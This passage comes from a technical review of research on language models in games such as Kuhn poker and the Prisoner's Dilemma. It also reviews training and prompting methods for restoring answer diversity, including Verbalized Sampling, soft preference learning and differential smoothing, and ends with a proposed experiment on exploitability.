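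They scored these beliefs against the ones Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary Kuhn poker has only three cards, so a player with the queen knows that the opponent holds the jack or the king. In most equilibria, the first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so the correct probability of a king after a bet is 75%. A player who ignored the bet and stayed at 50% would be a total variation distance of 0.25 from the correct belief.

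When the models had no memory of earlier hands and played at temperature zero, their stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 from the target on average. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have given a distance of 0.34 to 0.35. A player who kept the starting probabilities and ignored everything the opponent did would have been 0.17 to 0.23 away, closer than all three models. The target is not always right, because the researchers also applied it to an opponent that always bets, whose bets carry no information.

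The models' moves were best replies to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. Some models hardly reacted to the state of the game, so Kingston and colleagues separately examined the cases where moves mostly responded to it. In those cases, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below. The mismatch between beliefs and moves may partly come from the prompts, because the request for a belief described an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the request for a move did not describe the opponent.

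Temperature affected the models' moves much more than their beliefs. At temperature zero, the model's move never varied with the state of the game in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, although the equilibrium strategy did vary with the state in 10 of those 16. Raising the temperature to 0.2 reduced the number of combinations with unvarying moves from 16 to 5, but the beliefs stayed about as far from the target as before.

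### The word "Cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Beliefs about the opponent should not matter in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. In the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds. When answering directly, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The researchers then changed the prompt step by step. They removed a sentence that named the equilibrium, presented the game as a neutral task, rescaled the payoffs without changing the equilibrium, and finally replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player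 cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated nearly every time as long as the moves had their usual names. Llama-3-8B's defection depended on whether it recognised the game, since it cooperated much more often when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

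The larger models did not cooperate unconditionally. When any of them played Llama-3-8B, both players soon defected in almost every round. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced cooperation. With it, Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to almost never cooperating, and the Qwen models defected in most rounds on average.

### A late shift towards cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the words Cooperate and Defect after each layer. In Llama-3-8B, Defect led for the first 24 of 32 layers. Cooperate then rose to 95% of the two words' combined probability near the end, before the final layer cut it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, Cooperate also rose late, to 97%, but the final layer reduced it only to 82%. In Qwen2.5-72B, it reached 97% and finished at 59%.

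The researchers argue that the size of this last correction determines whether a model cooperates. The final readings match direct play, since the two models above 50% cooperated and the one below it defected. However, the paper makes its comparison with play after reasoning, where it counts Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative. In the paper's own results, that model almost always defected after reasoning, so the claimed ranking fails.

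The readings also come from prompts that asked for reasoning and lacked the usual chat format. Llama-3-8B continued these prompts with phrases such as "Please respond with your answer", so neither action word was its most likely next token. When the researchers turned the game into a neutral task, the 8B model's readings stayed almost the same, but its play shifted towards cooperation.

Their evidence that a direction inside Llama-3-8B can control the two words is stronger. Clamping it at one layer moved the share of Cooperate from 0% to 93%, and the model still wrote fluent text. But when they recalculated the direction from new prompts, they got nearly unrelated directions that had much less effect when clamped.

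It also isn't clear that the original direction represents cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get the most, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward whatever the other does. Steering that increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the model favour the hare. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction taken from a game about giving money away had more consistent effects. Adding this direction raised the share of money that a model entrusted to another player from 16% to 43%, and reversing it lowered the share to 3%. Adding it also raised contributions to a common fund.

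### Forty-eight neutral games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether the models could find equilibria without familiar names by generating 48 games with random payoffs and calling the moves Circle and Square. Qwen2.5-72B's play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, measured by Nash distance, in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17%, Llama-3-8B's in 8% and Llama-3-70B's in none. No model's sampled play came that close in the twelve games whose only equilibrium was mixed.

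In the six games that were social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The paper concludes that no model got stuck on cooperation, but Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of these games. The researchers also applied the logit lens to six games, two of them social dilemmas, and did not find the distinctive late rise in any of them.

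These results weaken the paper's claim that the models can play equilibria but a circuit triggered by certain words suppresses this ability. If that were so, removing those words should have led to equilibrium play more often. Qwen2.5-72B, however, fits the claim in the six dilemmas, where it cooperated at most 1% of the time.

### RLHF and cooperation

Models often cooperate more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that people whose partners changed between rounds cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several small post-trained models exceeded 80%. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three models that did not reason before acting cooperated in almost every round, whether they saw none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls models surprisingly cooperative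 in the prisoner's dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite Brookins and DeBacker, who in 2024 attributed GPT-4's cooperation to RLHF.

Finished models differ more than we would expect if RLHF always had this effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models, using abstract names for the moves. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and sometimes differed widely between models from the same company. *M-CARE* (2026) found that two copies of Mistral 7B always cooperated, while two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. It concludes that cooperation does not simply increase with the amount of RLHF, and calls for comparisons with base models.

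Reasoning accounts for some of the differences in cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models with built-in reasoning, such as o1, cooperated less than models without it, such as GPT-4o. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the same in games where players contribute to a common fund. Those models also differed in their training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. But Llama-3-70B, with its weights unchanged, stopped cooperating when prompted to reason.

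Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to one base model, Llama-3-8B. The share of Cooperate passed 60% by layer 13, rose to about 99% and did not fall at the end. Post-training therefore seems to have restrained a tendency the model already had, perhaps from human writing. This result comes from a single pair of models and an earlier version of the prompts, and the base model did not play any games.

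Liu and colleagues measured how one model actually played at seven checkpoints, averaging its cooperation over five games, including a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares the base model with two later checkpoints, one after SFT and RLHF and the next after a further stage called IFRL.

| Past rounds shown | Base | After RLHF | After IFRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 56% | 67% |
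| Up to 2 | 54% | 58% | 64% |
| Up to 40 | 46% | 39% | 53% |

SFT and RLHF together hardly changed cooperation in one-shot decisions. They raised it slightly when the model saw a short record and lowered it when the model saw a long one. Cooperation rose more after IFRL in every case. IFRL also made the model less responsive to the payoffs. With the long record, the fitted drop in cooperation across the range of payoffs shrank from 12.6 percentage points after RLHF to 0.75 after IFRL.

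## Attempts to restore variability

Attempts to restore variety also test what removed it. If changing only the prompt restores variety, the model must still be able to produce the missing answers. If changing the preference objective restores it while the data is held constant, the old objective was at least part of the cause.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each. The model writes all five in one reply, and the user or a program picks one, at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. To get more unusual jokes, the user can require every probability to be below 10%.

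Verbalized Sampling asks a model for a distribution of replies instead of a single reply. The idea is that even if a model always gives its most likely reply, the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list. In one example, five direct requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke about a flat tyre, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes. The method relies on post-trained models being able to describe distributions that they can't sample from. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed the 50 US states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a public collection of training text.

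Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. They also tested asking for a list without probabilities. The poem columns below average their results for nine models, with another model judging quality. The other two columns come from 100 replies to each of 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state".

| Request | Poem diversity | Poem quality | Right answers found | Replies that were right |
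|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 10% | 100% |
| A list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 64% | 96% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 67% | 96% |

Verbalized Sampling asks a model to list several responses with their probabilities. Asking for a list accounts for about two thirds of the method's gain in poem diversity and nearly all of its gain in correct answers found. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all the answers achieved 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

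The average quality scores don't show how much results differ between models. With Verbalized Sampling, poem quality rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Quality also declines if the prompt asks for too many answers in one reply. When a question has only one right answer, the extra answers are mostly wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by successive Tülu 3 70B checkpoints. The base model scored 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30 at every stage after the base model. A different prompt could therefore still recover the variety that DPO removed from single answers. About a third of the base model's variety did not return, and it was already missing after SFT. Losing some of it may not matter if the base model's extra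 variety included incoherent poems.

The test most relevant to games used dice rolls. The average KL divergence from a fair die was 0.93 for single answers, 0.06 for lists and 0.03 for Verbalized Sampling. A player would still need a random-number tool to pick a move from the list.

When models simulated people deciding how much to donate to a charity, the method also brought the overall distribution of donations closer to the real one, but it only slightly improved predictions for individuals. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations fell from 0.39 to 0.20 on average, while the average error for individual dialogues fell from 0.65 to 0.63.

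### Why a higher temperature often fails

Raising the temperature flattens the probability distribution at every token, which makes nonsensical tokens more likely too. Suppose that at each step a model gives 99.9% to one sensible token and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among 10,000 nonsensical ones. At a temperature of 1.4, the nonsensical tokens together get about 9%. The chance of writing 100 tokens without any nonsense falls from 90% to less than 0.01%. Real models often have several sensible tokens to choose from, but even a small increase in the chance of an error at each token adds up over a long answer.

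Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia at the normal sampling temperature, but when the temperature was 1.4, one story turned into misspelt words and fragments of code.

Another approach varies the idea while keeping the wording stable. *Intent Factored Generation* has the model choose keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then write the answer at a lower one. *SimpleStrat* uses stratified sampling, dividing the possible answers into groups and drawing from each. Its motivating example is a model that picked rock 99 times out of 100. The method improved coverage up to fivefold on questions with many answers. Both methods depend on the model or program finding sensible alternatives.

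### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft preference learning changes the training objective instead of the prompt. Slocum and colleagues separate the KL penalty's two jobs, keeping β for the pull towards the reference model and giving entropy its own weight, written here as η:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + η × (entropy of π) + β × Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) × exp(r(y)/η)

and the odds between two answers become

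new odds = (reference odds)^(β/η) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/η)

where p is again the share of raters who prefer the first answer. Setting η equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising η weakens both the raters' majority and the reference model's habits.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which the reference model gives A 99 times for every B and 80% of raters prefer B. A model that matched the raters would give A 20% of the time.

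| Objective | β | η | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Soft preference learning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Soft preference learning | 0.1 | 1 | 28% |
| Entropy without a reference | 0 | 1 | 20% |

Soft preference learning acts like applying a temperature of η/β to the probabilities that a DPO model at its optimum gives to whole answers. It therefore cannot make a nonsensical answer more likely than a good one if the good one was more likely under the DPO model.

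Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with soft preference learning on the same preference data, with β at 0.1. They compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. In all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher token temperatures. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method they tried, including those that discard unlikely tokens. Quality still declined as η rose, although the answers never became mostly nonsensical.

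In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. It matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Models trained with more entropy did worse on a single attempt, so the method suits users who can check many answers.

Raising η during training also improved calibration. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO left the model less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from, but a higher η brought calibration error below the SFT model's, with similar accuracy. Since the preference data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the usual objective causes some of the overconfidence. It is weaker evidence about belief revision, because flatter probabilities can reduce overconfidence without making the model weigh new information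 any better.

When a game move is a single token, the theory predicts that applying a temperature to whole answers has no advantage over raising the token temperature, since the two are equivalent. The methods could differ when the model reasons before it moves, because a higher token temperature might garble the reasoning.

### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues started from the desired result, a model whose probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), and worked out which objective would produce it. Let R(π) be a bonus that depends only on an answer's probability. At the maximum of the average of r + R(π), the quantity

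r + R(π) + π R′(π)

must be the same for every answer. If the probabilities are to match the rewards, r must equal log π plus a constant. It follows that

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants don't affect the optimum. The remaining objective is the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of 1 and no reference model, as in the last row of the table above.

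In practice, this objective produced unnatural text. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, and a reward model may score such strings unreliably. In OPT-1.3B, perplexity (higher when text is harder to predict) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, the model then matches the raters' preferences among answers above the threshold. They used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which would exclude nearly every complete answer, so they presumably applied the thresholds token by token. The proof is about complete answers and would not directly apply to that version.

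The table compares two Llama-2-7B models at β = 1. The first row shows how far each model's preferences between pairs of answers were from the reward model's.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Xiao and colleagues' model matched the reward model's preferences about 30% more closely, but its answers were more than twice as long and slightly less natural. Entropy fell even though the method rewards it. The values are small enough to be averages per token, and if they are, the longer answers could still have had more entropy in total, so the values don't show whether repeated answers became more varied. Xiao and colleagues intend this matching only for matters of opinion or taste. If 20% of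 raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches them will be wrong 20% of the time.

### Rewarding variety in reinforcement learning

When a program can check which answers are correct, reinforcement learning can reward variety more selectively. Gai and colleagues first tried a bonus for any unlikely answer. The bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that often has many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that have fewer solutions. A penalty on entropy had the opposite effect on both.

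Their alternative, differential smoothing, rewards unlikely answers only if they are correct:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − γ log π_base(y)

If the program recognises every correct answer, their probabilities at the optimum are proportional to π_base(y)^(1 − γ/β). For example, if β is 0.1 and the base model gives one correct answer twice as often as another, a γ of 0.05 reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.4, and a γ of 0.1 makes the two answers equally common. The full method also makes wrong answers less varied. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, it improved both accuracy on the first attempt and the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. More variety therefore need not reduce accuracy when training can distinguish variety among correct answers from variety among wrong ones.

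Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides an answer's reward by how often that answer occurs in the current batch. This cancels the advantage that common answers get from being reinforced more often. Without a KL penalty, each answer's probability settles in proportion to its reward. For example, if two correct answers have a reward of 1 and a wrong answer has a reward of 0, each correct answer ends up with a probability of 50%.

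One experiment compared ordinary training with the scaled version on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, ordinary training concentrated on one of the four regions, while the scaled version found all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 regions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Training a model to give answers in proportion to their rewards lowers the average reward when answers differ in quality. If one answer earns 1 and another 0.5, the model gives the worse one a third of the time, and its average reward is 0.83. The rule also fits poorly with reward models trained on human preferences. Adding 10 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but it would make those two answers almost equally common. For stories, someone must also decide when two texts count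 as the same answer.

Two methods let users control how varied a model's answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to explicit mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to give varied answers through a controllable sampling interface before reinforcement learning begins. The paper reports that this preserved diversity during later training on mathematics and code, whereas diversity collapsed when training started from a standard supervised fine-tuned model.

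### Fine-tuning towards a known distribution

SFT accounts for much of the lost variety in the checkpoint comparisons, but it can restore variety if the examples come from the right distribution. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, researchers trained four small post-trained models on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt included a question and a description of a demographic group.

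Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning that their answers matched one another too often. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on smaller datasets could raise the ratio. On one survey, it rose to 2.22 for Qwen3.5 2B, the model that started closest to the human level, before falling again.

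Small samples tend to reduce variety. For example, if someone flips a fair coin ten times and generates new flips using the observed proportions, two new flips will match 55% of the time on average instead of 50%, because any accidental imbalance makes matches more common. A model's initial tendencies can have the opposite effect. The paper proves that the gap between the model's collision probability (the chance that two samples match) and the target's cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence of the target from the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

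A repeat of the experiment used programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Initially, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were too similar and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. The comparison included any program with valid syntax, whether or not it solved the problem, so it doesn't show that the improved balance came from useful solutions.

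These results count against the idea that SFT always narrows a model. They fit Karouzos and colleagues' explanation that the range of the training examples matters. The main drawback is that developers need thousands of examples from the distribution they want. For games, the right distribution also depends on the purpose. Human moves would be the right target for predicting people, but a model that copied them would also copy people's exploitable habits.

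### Training on a Bayesian reasoner's answers

A model can be trained to revise its beliefs without being trained to vary its answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied an assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, it chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, then sees which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about each feature.

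The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study by Qiu and colleagues. One had learned to imitate the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the other had learned to give the user's actual choice. The program's recommendations reflect what an assistant could know at that point. The user's actual choice also depends on preferences that the earlier rounds may not have revealed, so it is a noisier training signal for how to use the evidence.

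| Measure | Trained on Bayesian advice | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| Matches when a program acted on the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Error in decoded beliefs before the last round (KL divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The original model scored close to the 33% expected by chance. The second row shows the scores for the best recommendations calculated from each model's beliefs, as read by linear probes. These hardly improved on the Bayes-trained model's own choices, but they raised the score of the model trained on actual choices by 9 points. Training on actual choices had therefore left a gap between beliefs and actions, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found in games.

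To check that the beliefs affected behaviour, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of each model's hidden state with a pattern representing a particular preference. The Bayes-trained model then scored 77% for making the appropriate recommendation, with equal weight given to cases where the advice should change and cases where it shouldn't. The other model scored 52%. Using the Bayes-trained model's patterns raised its score to 61%, so better beliefs explained only part of the difference.

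The method needs a task for which someone can calculate the right answer. The result comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference-based fine-tuning, and the training did not make the models' choices more random. Both trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did. This suits recommendations to a user with fixed preferences, but an opponent in matching pennies could exploit such predictable choices.

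### An experiment that would test the cause

No evaluation described here includes an opponent who exploits predictable moves, whether of soft preference learning, preference matching, differential smoothing or inverse probability scaling. A direct test would be to train several copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs with soft preference learning, changing only η. With β fixed at 0.1, one copy would use η = 0.1, which is ordinary DPO, and the others would use 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Each setting would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

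The copies would then play rock-paper-scissors and Foster's game, with and without reasoning, against an opponent that learns their habits from one set of replies and then plays against a separate set. If the usual preference objective makes models exploitable because it narrows their choices, exploitability should fall as η rises. Running the ordinary DPO copy at higher temperatures would show whether the new objective does more than flatten the output distribution.

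Foster's game matters because more randomness can be harmful in it. With a prize multiplier of 8, Row can earn an average of $20 if Column never plays Left, but $45 if Column plays Left half the time. A copy that had only become more random would improve at rock-paper-scissors but could do much worse in this game.

The same copies could also estimate, after each move, the chance that an opponent is a rock-lover. Each rock should add 0.69 to the log-odds. If a higher η reduced firmness but didn't change how much each rock added, the usual objective would affect how strongly a model holds its beliefs but not how it weighs evidence. If a higher η brought the amount added closer to 0.69, the usual objective would also have impaired updating. Researchers would need to measure token probabilities and also ask for stated percentages, since a higher η could flatten the token probabilities without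 changing the stated percentages.
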